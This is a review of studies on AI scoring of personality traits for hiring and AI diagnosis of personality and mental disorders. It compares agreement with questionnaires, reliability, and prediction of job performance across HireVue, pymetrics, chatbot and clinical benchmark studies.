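If seven models' scores each correlate 0.30 with a trait measure (*r*) and 0.7 with one another (*c*), their average correlates 0.35 with that measure. If *c* were 0.3, the average would correlate 0.47. Averaging helps most when models make different mistakes, but in practice they share many. Zhu and colleagues found agreement of 0.54 to 0.76 between three models' trait scores.

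Wright and colleagues had seven commercial language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, score the Big Five from one group's recordings of their spontaneous streams of thought and another group's daily video diaries. The models differed in how well their scores agreed with self-reports, and scores averaged across all seven agreed best.

In other studies, the language model both holds the conversation and scores it. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short chats with each of 33 participants, four for each trait. One question was "Tell me about the last time someone asked you for help or a favor". The model could ask follow-up questions until it had enough material or the participant had sent ten messages. A second instance of the model then read all 20 chats and scored the traits. The correlations between these scores and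 those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

With 33 people, though, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.64. Matšenas and colleagues also describe the average chat and questionnaire scores for three traits as "statistically equivalent". They found no significant difference, but a real difference could easily go unnoticed in such a small group, as they partly concede.

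### Comparing applicants' gameplay with employees'

The company pymetrics offered employers a tool that never asked applicants to describe themselves. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers.

pymetrics had 16 online games, designed to measure such things as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. Suppose a retail chain wanted to use them to select shop managers. The procedure had five steps.

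1. The chain chose at least 50 of its current managers, and pymetrics recorded many features of the way they played.
2. pymetrics drew random profiles of other players from its database.
3. It trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, to tell the managers' gameplay from the random profiles.
4. Each applicant played 12 or 16 of the games, and the classifier turned the features of her play into a number *p* between 0 and 1.
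5. If *p* was above 0.5, the result was "recommend", and if it was below 0.5, "do not recommend".

About 42% of applications received a "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection because employers receive far too many applications to review them all. Some employers preferred a finer scale, with a "highly recommend" category or five tiers.

The number *p* shows how much an applicant's play resembles that of the chosen employees, though it is easy to misread as the probability that she will do well. Suppose that 6% of the managers and 3% of the random profiles play roughly the way she does. If the two groups have equal weight in training, a well-fitted classifier gives her 6 / (6 + 3) = 0.67, and she passes. A score of 0.5 would mean that her way of playing is equally common in both groups.

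Players who resemble current employees may or may not be good at the job. If the chain's founder was cautious and liked to hire cautious people, the classifier will favour cautious players, even if bolder managers would sell more. The random profiles may include people who would be excellent at the job. The chain can influence the outcome mainly by choosing which managers to use in the first step. If it picks mediocre ones, the classifier will favour players who resemble them.

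The games may well measure risk-taking or planning, but the recommendation is not a score on either. Checking it against a questionnaire, as one would a conscientiousness score, therefore makes little sense. Its value depends almost entirely on whether it predicts performance, which Bommasani and colleagues didn't have the data to test.

pymetrics stored each applicant's gameplay and used it again if she applied for another job through the platform within 330 days. One bad afternoon could thus count against her with several employers. In most cases a different classifier would judge the same record, but the researchers found 42 classifiers that more than one company used, and these gave an applicant exactly the same number each time.

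### Why some studies find good agreement and others almost none

Wright and colleagues report that language models' agreement with self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, including the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others. Zhu and colleagues found hardly any agreement between language models and self-reports. They used interviews with 555 American adults from research on stressful events and life changes, 518 of whom had complete questionnaire scores. The participants talked about their day, a difficult experience, how they coped, and a bad and a good recent event. GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model then predicted their answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

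For single items, correlations between the predicted and real answers ranged from −0.18 to 0.27. The highest correlation for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. The researchers also sorted people into low, moderate and high on each trait and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If a model and the questionnaire agree on the category for 49% of people, and chance alone would produce 45% agreement, kappa is (0.49 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.07. The highest kappa for any model and trait was 0.11, and most were close to zero.

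| Study | Tool | Material | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman and colleagues | Elastic net trained on interviewers' ratings | Mock video interviews | Interviewers' ratings | 0.37 |
| Hickman and colleagues | Elastic net trained on self-reports | Mock video interviews | 50 to 60 items | 0.07 |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 short chats | 50 items | 0.38 to 0.58 |
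| Zhu and colleagues | Four language models | Interviews about recent events | 10 items | At most 0.27 |
| Wright and colleagues | Average of seven language models | Streams of thought, video diaries | Self-reports | Similar to or above benchmarks |

The material probably explains much of the gap. An interview about recent events shows how someone felt and behaved during those events, which may not be typical of that person. One participant in Zhu and colleagues' study described a sociable week of recruitment events and outings with friends. The model rated the person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the self-report score was 2.0. Diaries kept over several days give a model more evidence of what is usual for a person. Matšenas and colleagues also wrote their questions to bring out the five traits. The amount of text matters too, at least when texts are short. When Zhu and colleagues gave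 GPT-4.1 Mini only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations fell below 0.06.

A short questionnaire also limits the agreement that any tool can reach. Zhu and colleagues used one with two items per trait. If two items correlate at 0.3, the reliability of their sum is 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.46, while ten such items would reach 0.81. Random error in the questionnaire multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which is 0.68 for two items and 0.90 for ten. A tool that would correlate at 0.40 with an error-free questionnaire would therefore correlate at only 0.27 with the short one and 0.36 with the long one. This makes the result of 0.27 look less bad, but the weakest results would still be weak after correcting for this error. GPT-4.1 Mini's correlation of 0.065 for neuroticism would rise only to about 0.10.

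The way the researchers prepared the text may have done further damage. Zhu and colleagues describe removing punctuation and very common words from the transcripts. The standard list they used includes "I", "am" and "not", so "I am not lazy" would become "lazy". If the models received the text in this form, they lacked information that a human reader would consider essential. Hickman and colleagues also removed common words, but first attached "not" to the word that followed it.

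There are other reasons to be cautious about the single-item results. Every model's predictions for "is outgoing, sociable" correlated slightly negatively with people's answers, although extraversion is the easiest trait to score in most of the other studies. The earlier version of the study also labels the same item "has few artistic interests" in the prompt and "is full of energy" in the results.

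Lack of training doesn't seem to be the main problem. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same interviews, including Llama 3.1 and the older language model RoBERTa, and no correlation exceeded 0.26. However, they had only a few hundred interviews, which is very little for training a language model, and they name this as a limitation.

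The favourable result for the seven-model average and the weak result for the 555 interviews are therefore compatible. Language models can infer something about how people see themselves from suitable material, but may infer almost nothing from an interview about other topics. An employer or clinic can't assume that a result from video diaries will apply to its own interviews.

The newest model named in these studies is GPT-5 Mini, from 2025. It did no better than GPT-4.1 Mini on the 555 interviews, although GPT-4 clearly outperformed GPT-3.5 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The much stronger models of late 2026 may well score personality more accurately from the same transcript. But they can't detect habits that the person's words don't reveal, and part of any improvement wouldn't show up on a two-item scale.

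### Whether the scores stay the same

Personality traits are lasting, so a person's score should change little from one month to the next. Hickman and colleagues had 99 students take the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average. Scores from models trained on interviewers' ratings correlated across the two interviews at 0.70 for extraversion, 0.65 for conscientiousness, 0.52 for openness, 0.43 for agreeableness and 0.23 for emotional stability. For comparison, the researchers cite correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 for personality questionnaires taken six years apart.

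In a harder test, one model scored the first interview and a model trained on a different sample scored the second, roughly as if two vendors' products had assessed the same applicant in the same month. The correlation was still 0.66 for extraversion and 0.53 for conscientiousness, but it fell to 0.31 for openness, 0.19 for agreeableness and 0.05 for emotional stability. Two products' scores for emotional stability might therefore be almost unrelated.

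The models trained on self-reports are an example of high reliability without validity. Their scores for emotional stability were quite stable, at 0.76, but in new samples they correlated with people's self-reports at only about 0.10. The scores evidently reflected something constant about the students, perhaps a feature of their voices or vocabulary, that was mostly unrelated to the trait.

Zhang and colleagues invited 145 people back for a second interview after 7 to 24 months. GPT-4's scores from the two interviews correlated at 0.59 for extraversion and 0.39 for conscientiousness, well below the 0.80 they cite as the recommended minimum for selection. Part of the instability came from GPT-4, since its scores varied even when the text was identical. Dividing these figures by the correlations between repeated runs (0.79 and 0.61) suggests that they would be about 0.75 and 0.64 without this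 variation. Averaging several runs would therefore be an easy way to make the scores more stable. The rest of the change came from the people, who may have told different stories or been in a different mood.

GPT-4 also rated the applicants' overall interview performance. These ratings were its most stable, at 0.85, but giving every applicant the average rating would have come closer to the ratings of professional recruiters.

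### Whether the scores tell traits apart

An employer hiring a careful accountant needs a conscientiousness score that doesn't simply rise with charm. In Hickman and colleagues' tests on new samples, scores from the models trained on interviewers' ratings correlated somewhat more strongly with ratings of the same trait (0.37 on average) than with ratings of other traits (about 0.20). With the models from one of the three samples, the scores for different traits correlated more strongly with each other (0.39) than with interviewers' ratings of the same trait (0.36).

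One cause, visible in the weights, is that speaking more words raised both the extraversion and the conscientiousness score in all three samples, so an applicant who talks at length gains on both. Matšenas and colleagues saw something similar with Gemini. When they grouped the scores by similarity, conscientiousness from the chats was placed next to extraversion from the chats rather than conscientiousness from the questionnaire.

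Human interviewers also have trouble distinguishing between traits. A person who makes a good impression in one respect tends to get good ratings in others. Hickman and colleagues found that their models distinguished between traits better than human raters had in an earlier study of personality interviews.

### Score levels and confidence

Correlations don't show whether scores are too high or too low overall, so an employer or clinic that uses a cut-off has to check this separately. Zhu and colleagues found that all their models gave too many moderate and high scores. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, some models put nearly 300 more of the 518 participants in the high category than the questionnaire did. The researchers suspect that the training that makes language models helpful and agreeable also leads them to describe people as pleasant and well organised.

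Zhang and colleagues found similar leniency when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated interview performance. Both models gave many applicants high marks that differed little, especially when the prompt left out the job description. When the researchers simulated hiring fewer than ten of the 685 applicants, the models' choices overlapped with the recruiters' by less than 10%.

Some common measures of accuracy hide such problems. GPT-4.1 Mini's scores for openness were off by only 0.54 points on average, the smallest error in Zhu and colleagues' study, but their correlation with the questionnaire scores was only 0.02. Most people scored near the middle of the scale, so a guess near the middle was rarely far wrong. Llama 3.3 was within one category of the questionnaire for every participant on three traits, but there were only three categories, so a program could achieve this by rating everyone moderate.

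A tool could still be useful if employers could tell which of its scores to trust. A language model can output a confidence level with each score, and these levels are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the scores given 80% confidence are right. Matšenas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4's confidence levels corresponded poorly to its accuracy. An employer who had a recruiter review only the low-confidence scores would then miss many of the wrong ones.

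The people assessed can't reliably identify errors in their own profiles. In a study by Matšenas and colleagues, participants rated their chat-based profiles and their questionnaire results as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. Yet the two sets of scores agreed only moderately, and their levels differed significantly for agreeableness and extraversion.

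## Whether automated scores predict job performance

The shop's owners want to know which applicant will manage it well. Testing whether automated scores predict this requires comparing applicants' scores with their later work, rather than with questionnaire results. Psychologists have done this for decades with questionnaires and ordinary interviews, but only a few times with automated scores.

### How psychologists validate a selection tool

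Validation starts with a job analysis. For a shop manager's job, a psychologist observes managers, asks them and their bosses what the work demands, and works out which qualities matter. She then needs a measure of performance. Supervisors' ratings are a common choice, although *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) describes a large body of research in which such ratings bunch near the middle of the scale and are often too lenient. Sales figures are less subjective, but they also depend on the shop's location.

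A researcher can test whether automated scores predict job performance with a predictive or a concurrent study. In a predictive study, applicants take the test, and some months later the employer measures the performance of those it hired. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test, which gives quicker results. However, employees have less reason than applicants to polish their answers, so the test may work differently in real hiring.

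Random error in performance ratings tends to make their measured correlation with automated scores too low. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for this. For example, a correlation of 0.24 with a reliability of 0.6 becomes 0.24 / √0.6 = 0.31.

The correlation also falls when the people in the study differ little in their scores, which psychologists call range restriction. If the owners hire only high scorers, they never learn how the low scorers would have done. If *r* is the correlation among employees and *U* is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores, the usual estimate for all applicants is

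*rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

If applicants' scores vary one and a half times as much as employees' scores, correcting for range restriction raises a correlation of 0.24 to 0.35. The correction can make a test look much better, and it is justified only if the range was restricted.

Finally, the psychologist has to check the result on new people, to rule out overfitting (weights that suit only the original group).

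### What older methods achieve

For many years, employers and psychologists relied on Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of how well selection methods predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that these methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than previously thought. Earlier researchers had taken large corrections for range restriction from predictive studies and applied them to all studies, but about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and in those the range is usually only slightly restricted. Some psychologists dispute this and think the new estimates are too low.

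The table shows some of the validity estimates from a follow-up article by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The estimates include a correction for error in the performance measure. Validity varies between workplaces, and the last column gives the value it should exceed in about nine out of ten workplaces.

| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Exceeded in nine of ten workplaces |
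|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness, items worded for work | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness, all questionnaires | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Extraversion | – | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Agreeableness | – | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Emotional stability | – | 0.09 | −0.01 |
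| Openness | – | 0.06 | −0.03 |

Methods tied to a particular job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. Personality questionnaires have long produced modest results. According to *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, a 1965 review found it "difficult to advocate, with a clear conscience" the use of personality measures for most employment decisions. Conscientiousness is the best predictor of the five traits, and rewording the items to refer to work, for instance by adding "at work", seems to help a little.

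These figures limit what employers can expect from software that imitates a questionnaire. Suppose a chatbot's conscientiousness score correlates at 0.45 with a questionnaire score, which in turn correlates at 0.21 with job performance. If the chatbot's score is related to performance only through what it shares with the questionnaire, its correlation with performance will be about 0.45 × 0.21 = 0.09. To predict better, it has to capture something related to performance that the questionnaire misses. This is possible because an interview also shows how people explain themselves and deal with questions.

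Sackett and colleagues did not cover automated video interviews or game-based tests, for which they were still waiting for enough studies to accumulate.

### Competency scores from video interviews

The most direct evidence on automated scores comes from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which sells such interviews. Their software scores 15 competencies, or clusters of knowledge, skills and personal qualities that matter at work. One, dependability, resembles conscientiousness, but others, such as problem solving, are not personality traits.

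The team hired 30 people to rate real applicants' recorded answers against written descriptions of weak, middling and excellent answers. It then trained a model for each competency to reproduce the ratings from the transcript, without using voice or facial expressions. The models' scores correlated with the raters' at 0.66 on average. The team used job analysis to choose the competencies for each job, then applied the models to people at five organisations.

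| Job | Competencies scored | Performance measure | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | 0.27 |
| Sporting goods, call centre | Five, including service orientation | Quality score | 165 | 0.23 |
| Insurance service, call centre | Five, including team orientation | Customer satisfaction | 259 | 0.26 |
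| Factory maintenance | Safety and compliance | Supervisor's rating | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance service, call centre | Composure, problem solving | Supervisor's rating | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation, weighted by the number of people, is 0.24, and the true average for groups like these probably lies between about 0.18 and 0.29. The models were trained on other applicants' interviews, not on these people's performance, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. Four of the five studies used a predictive design, and some measured outcomes other than supervisor ratings.

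Liff and colleagues compare their 0.24 with an uncorrected average of 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people, and describe their figure as lower but in a comparable range. The comparison is indirect, because nobody had independently rated the same applicants' interviews. The 0.32 is also based on 105 results from many kinds of jobs, whereas four of HireVue's five samples come from call centres, where talking well is much of the work. The software's score for communication correlated at 0.74 on average with its scores for the other competencies, so all of them may partly measure how well a person talks. The scores might predict performance less well in shop X from the earlier example, where the work is mainly stock and accounts.

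The team did not preregister its analyses, so outsiders can't rule out less favourable studies for other clients. Even so, the results are evidence that an automated interview score can modestly predict job performance.

HireVue's account of its assessment science lists validities of 0.55 to 0.74 for its interview assessments. These are correlations with trained raters' scores, and employers should take care not to confuse them with correlations with job performance.

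### Personality scores from interviews and chatbots

The evidence is much weaker for personality scores. In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025), who co-wrote several of the studies under review, defends the use of machine learning in hiring. Campion concludes that it predicts performance as well as or better than existing procedures. The evidence for this comes from software that scores skills and experience from applications, interviews and exercises. Campion writes that personality scores correlate with questionnaires but have not yet been shown to predict job performance.

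One small study compared automated personality scores with job performance. In *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained models on interviewers' ratings of low-stakes interviews and applied them to real job interviews. Among 107 applicants, the models' scores agreed more closely with interviewers' ratings than with ratings by the applicants themselves or their referees. The study also had supervisors' later performance ratings for 25 people. The correlations between these ratings and the personality scores were weak to moderate, and none was statistically significant.

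That result is weak evidence either way. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.24 about four times in five. Researchers would need about 134 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a larger study by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, used a chatbot to ask 130 American students and 88 working adults 15 questions about their past behaviour at work. A model trained on human ratings scored the typed answers, and so did Llama 3.1, which received only instructions and a rating scale. The researchers then tested whether either score improved on a Big Five questionnaire in predicting six outcomes.

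The clearest gains were in predicting citizenship behaviour, which means voluntary help such as showing new colleagues around. Among the working adults, the trained model's agreeableness score explained a further 10% of the differences between people in this behaviour, and Llama's explained a further 8%. Neither program added anything significant to the prediction of job performance.

The researchers ran 120 tests, one for each combination of five traits, six outcomes, two programs and two groups. About 20 were significant, compared with the six or so expected by chance. The scores probably contain some information that the questionnaire lacks. However, none of the participants was applying for a job, and all the outcomes were self-reported. Participants rated their own performance on statements such as "I am very competent at what I do", which may measure confidence as much as competence.

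For *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (2025), Dukanovic and Krpan worked with an HR start-up to build a GPT-4 chatbot for use in Serbia and Montenegro. The chatbot asked at least 15 open questions, one for each of three aspects of every Big Five trait. The 159 participants also completed a 50-item questionnaire. Forty-five of them were candidates for two positions at a bank, and the others were professionals who were not applying for a job.

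The chatbot's scores agreed moderately with the questionnaire for conscientiousness (0.45) and extraversion (0.44), and hardly at all for neuroticism. The "lower predictive validity" in the paper's subtitle refers to the participants' current education and job level. The chatbot's scores predicted neither. The questionnaire's conscientiousness score predicted education, but none of its scores significantly predicted job level. The study gives some reason to prefer the questionnaire, but doesn't show which would pick better bank staff.

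Dukanovic and Krpan also report that the chatbot was less prone than the questionnaire to social desirability bias, people's tendency to present themselves as better than they are. They matched 33 candidates with 33 similar professionals. On the questionnaire, the candidates rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and open than the professionals did. The candidates also scored over four points higher on a 13-item scale that detects people who claim improbable virtues. The chatbot's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly.

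The researchers call this robust evidence, but a real difference could easily go unnoticed in a group of 66, particularly since some of the chatbot's scores were not very reliable. The organisers had also told candidates that reports would use trait scores from psychometric tests, so some may have concluded that the questionnaire mattered more and tried less hard to impress the chatbot. Still, exaggerating is plausibly harder in an open answer, where a person has to come up with an example, than on a five-point scale.

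### When AI conducts the interview

Experiments in real hiring have produced more encouraging results, though for a different use of AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel with 53,660 applications, in which either an AI system or a human conducted the interview. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention, which is a real but limited outcome. But human recruiters evaluated all the candidates and decided whom to hire, so the experiment supports using AI to gather information about candidates and provides little evidence about automated scores.

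*Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments on a recruitment platform, in which recruiters drew up shortlists either from résumés alone or with reports on AI interviews. The candidates were then interviewed by a person who did not know how they had been shortlisted. Those chosen with the AI reports passed 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often, although the margin of error for the larger figure includes zero. The reports helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés contain little. Passing a second interview doesn't establish that someone will do the job well, and both interviews may favour fluent speakers.

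### Tools without independent evidence

Employers have bought and used automated tools that no independent researcher has checked against job performance. HireVue's results come mainly from its own staff. Bommasani and colleagues had the records of millions of pymetrics applications but no performance data. The most thorough study of personality scores from video interviews, by Hickman and colleagues, used mock interviews and did not examine job performance either. SIOP reports that the researchers advise organisations to proceed cautiously.

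A tool may still work without evidence that its scores predict job performance. A vendor can also justify a tool by showing that it scores something the job plainly requires. If applicants for a complaints desk answer an angry customer and software rates their replies, the link to the job is fairly clear. The link is much less clear when software infers emotional stability from a person's vocabulary, so the employer needs performance data in that case.

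Evidence that one product is valid is also only weak evidence that another is. Thousands of employers conduct structured interviews in roughly the same way, so the average result of many studies is a useful guide to how well another such interview will work. Two programs marketed as measuring conscientiousness, however, may have different training data, labels and features. In *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested one ready-made tool on video interviews and found no evidence that it measured extraversion or conscientiousness. Its neuroticism scores tended to correlate with other measures in the wrong direction. Campion likewise tells employers to evaluate the accuracy of vendors' products rather than assume it.

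A large employer could run its own study, but a chain that hires 20 managers a year would need almost seven years to reach a sample of 134. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the software.

Employers can also build a scoring tool by writing a prompt for a language model. Campion advised laypeople against this in 2025, and newer models still warrant caution. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) examined 4,600 ratings of answers to behavioural interview questions, produced by nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The models used the five-point scale so unevenly that it distinguished candidates no better than a scale with two equally common grades. Repeated ratings of the same answer were also unreliable. Scores with so little variation and so much random error are unlikely to predict job performance well.

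### AI-written answers and changed behaviour

Applicants can use language models too, by pasting a chatbot's question into another chatbot or reading a generated answer aloud to the camera. Liff and colleagues presented parts of their work in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so most of the people they studied probably answered without such help. Campion calls the effect of such help on validity a troubling question and found more questions than answers in the research.

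Suppose that 40% of applicants submit AI-written answers, and that their scores are unrelated to their performance but have the same average and spread as everyone else's. A correlation of 0.24 between scores and performance would then fall to 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.14.

The damage is greater if generated answers earn higher scores. If 40 of 100 applicants use AI, and half of them reach the shortlist but only one in six of the others do, the shortlist has 20 AI users and 10 others. The owners would then choose mostly among people whose scores don't predict their job performance.

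The real effect may be smaller because applicants have always had help from friends and interview guides, and someone who uses AI well to prepare may also use it well at work. Employers can watch for cheating with remote monitoring software, but Campion found no studies in human resources journals that tested whether the software works. They can also ask follow-up questions about details that only the applicant could know.

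Applicants may also behave differently because they know that software will score them. This needn't harm validity if everyone changes in the same way. If everyone spoke 20% longer, for example, their ranking would stay much the same. Validity suffers when only some applicants know what raises a score. Stevenor and colleagues found that most of their personality scores correlated strongly with the number of words an applicant spoke. A candidate who learns this from a coach or an online forum can raise their score by padding their answers.

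Participants typed an average of 48 words per question to Sylvara and colleagues' chatbot. People who answered the same questions from human interviewers in an earlier study spoke an average of 166. Typing is slower than talking, and the earlier participants were practising for real applications, so the chatbot probably explains only part of the difference. Shorter answers give any scorer less information.

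Some people don't finish automated assessments. Of the 264 responses to Dukanovic and Krpan's survey, only 159 came from people who then completed the chatbot conversation. In *Better Together*, some applicants dropped out when the employer required an AI interview. The pattern suggested that they were less motivated to find a job, not that they would have done badly in the interview. A validation study can't detect good applicants lost this way, because they never receive a score.

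### Comparison with a manager's interview

Defenders of automated scoring reply that it often replaces a poor procedure. Many applicants are interviewed by an untrained person, such as an area manager, who asks whatever comes to mind. The estimated correlation between unstructured interview ratings and job performance is only 0.19, and in about one workplace in ten these interviews don't predict performance at all.

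HireVue's competency scores pass this test. Correcting their correlation of 0.24 for error in the performance measures, again with an assumed reliability of 0.6, gives about 0.31, which is clearly better than 0.19 even allowing for the different jobs and the vendor's involvement. Such software is probably an improvement for an employer who has thousands of applicants and would otherwise rely on short, improvised conversations. It also saves time. Liff and colleagues calculate that rating 25,000 recorded interviews by hand, at half an hour each, would take 12,500 hours.

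The reply doesn't support personality scores from chatbots or games, for which no comparable figure exists, or show that AI is needed. A conscientiousness questionnaire worded for work has an estimated validity of 0.25 and costs very little, although most of the evidence probably comes from employees, who have less reason to exaggerate than applicants. The area manager could also switch to a structured interview, which has an estimated validity of 0.42. Much of the software's advantage over her probably comes from structure, since HireVue's applicants answered set questions and its models learned from scores that trained raters gave on a fixed scale.

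## How well AI diagnoses personality disorders and other mental disorders

Employers can eventually compare an applicant's score with job performance, but clinicians have no comparable outcome for checking a diagnosis. A diagnosis also requires much more information than a trait score contains.

### What a diagnosis requires

A psychiatrist assessing the man with the broken relationships and episodes of self-harm has to establish that his problems are lasting and severe, and also rule out other explanations. A few weeks of recklessness and little sleep may be mania. Heavy drinking, trauma or a neurological illness can also cause impulsive behaviour and mood changes. The psychiatrist watches how he moves and whether his expression fits what he is saying. Because he has harmed himself, someone also has to judge whether he is safe to go home.

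Patients rarely volunteer all the information needed for a diagnosis. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* describes how an interviewer who presses too hard may lose the patient's trust, while one who mainly reassures may never reach a diagnosis.

In *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, Wang and Jiang (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians to list ten possible diagnoses for each of 35 case descriptions from American licensing exams. Each description was at most 200 words long. ChatGPT-4o's lists included the correct diagnosis more often than the clinicians' lists did. When only the first diagnosis counted, ChatGPT-4o's accuracy fell by 69 percentage points and the clinicians' by 26. The clinicians were then more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

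### Borderline and narcissistic personality disorder in life stories

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic et al., 2025) compared AI models with professionals on seven life-story interviews in Polish. Three of the narrators had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was a healthy volunteer. Two psychiatrists and two psychologists had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. The interviews lasted 50 to 70 minutes each, and the seven transcripts totalled about 27,600 words.

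Three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists, with an average of 18.5 years of experience, read the transcripts without knowing the diagnoses. Sixteen model variants from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families did the same, three times each. For every case, the clinicians and models gave a diagnosis or "no disorder", a severity grade from 0 to 3, and a confidence rating.

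The main result averages the scores for diagnosis and severity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model family, scored 65.48%, and the professionals scored 43.57%. But this compares the best two of 16 variants with the average professional. The published detection rates imply that the 16 variants together gave the right diagnosis about 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. There were only seven cases, so each accounts for 14 percentage points, and the five-point gap is about a third of a case.

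| | Models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases detected | 98% | 67% |
| Borderline diagnoses that were correct | 73% | 100% |
| Narcissistic cases detected | 3.5% | 33% |
| Healthy volunteer recognised | 88% | 60% |
| Severity correct, borderline cases | 45% | 39% |
| Severity correct, narcissistic cases | 41% | 22% |

The models recognised nearly every case of borderline personality disorder, but they also gave this diagnosis about 53 times to people who didn't have it. Only the two Gemini Pro models ever diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder, and each recognised just one of the three cases. Most variants got 12 of their 21 attempts right, the score a model would get if it always recognised the three borderline cases and the healthy volunteer and always missed the narcissistic cases. A clinic couldn't correct this by running the model again or using a second one, because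 most models would make the same mistake.

Drożdż and colleagues suspect that models avoid the word "narcissistic" because it is stigmatising and because developers train them to be agreeable. The severity ratings fit this explanation, since the models graded the narcissistic cases more accurately than the professionals did. The format may also explain some of the missed diagnoses. The professionals missed two thirds of these cases too, and people with narcissistic traits may not reveal them when telling their own story.

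The professionals hardly agreed with each other on the diagnosis (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.11), so their average score is a poor guide to how any particular clinician would do. They also lacked most of what they normally rely on, because they couldn't see or question the patients. Some wrote that the text contained too little for a reliable diagnosis, and one declined to give definite diagnoses. The professionals described 19% of their diagnoses as guesses, while the models never used that option and never withheld a diagnosis. The test gave no points for saying the text was insufficient, although in a clinic that judgment would usually lead to another appointment.

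The models' written reasons were longer and more confident than the professionals', but length and confidence are weak evidence of accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B tied for third place although its explanations contained bad grammar and invented Polish words. Conversely, a convincing interpretation may leave out a lot. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2025), three models looked for common themes in the life stories of 24 patients with the disorder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's themes covered only 42% of the human researchers' themes, yet experts who had read the interviews rated its analysis about as highly as the human one.

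### Rating symptoms from a clinical interview

Psychiatrists usually record a patient's symptoms before making a diagnosis. In German-speaking countries, they often use the AMDP system, a list of 100 defined symptoms. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and 108 clinicians on this system. A trained actor played three patients, one each with depression, mania and schizophrenia, in filmed interviews of about half an hour. The clinicians watched one or more of the videos, and the models read the transcripts. Both groups rated each symptom as present, absent or "not assessable". Three senior psychiatrists had agreed on the correct ratings.

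GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 72% of ratings correct. The clinicians averaged 68%, but individual results ranged from 36% to 89%. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 for the detailed comparison. The last three columns of the table come from a simulation of what happens when two clinicians disagree.

| Interview | Clinicians | GPT-5.1 | Disputed items: random choice | Disputed items: board-certified clinician | Disputed items: GPT-5.1 |
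|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Mania | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

No difference between GPT-5.1 and the average clinician was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, 71% of the clinicians were still training as specialists, so the result is weak evidence about experienced psychiatrists. The ten models averaged only 61% under the same conditions, and Lenz and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of them makes AI look better than it would on new interviews.

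Pooling ratings helped the clinicians in this study, as pooling helped the academics who predicted item correlations for Schoenegger and colleagues. The clinicians' most common rating for each symptom was wrong 69 times out of 300, while GPT-5.1 was wrong 84 times.

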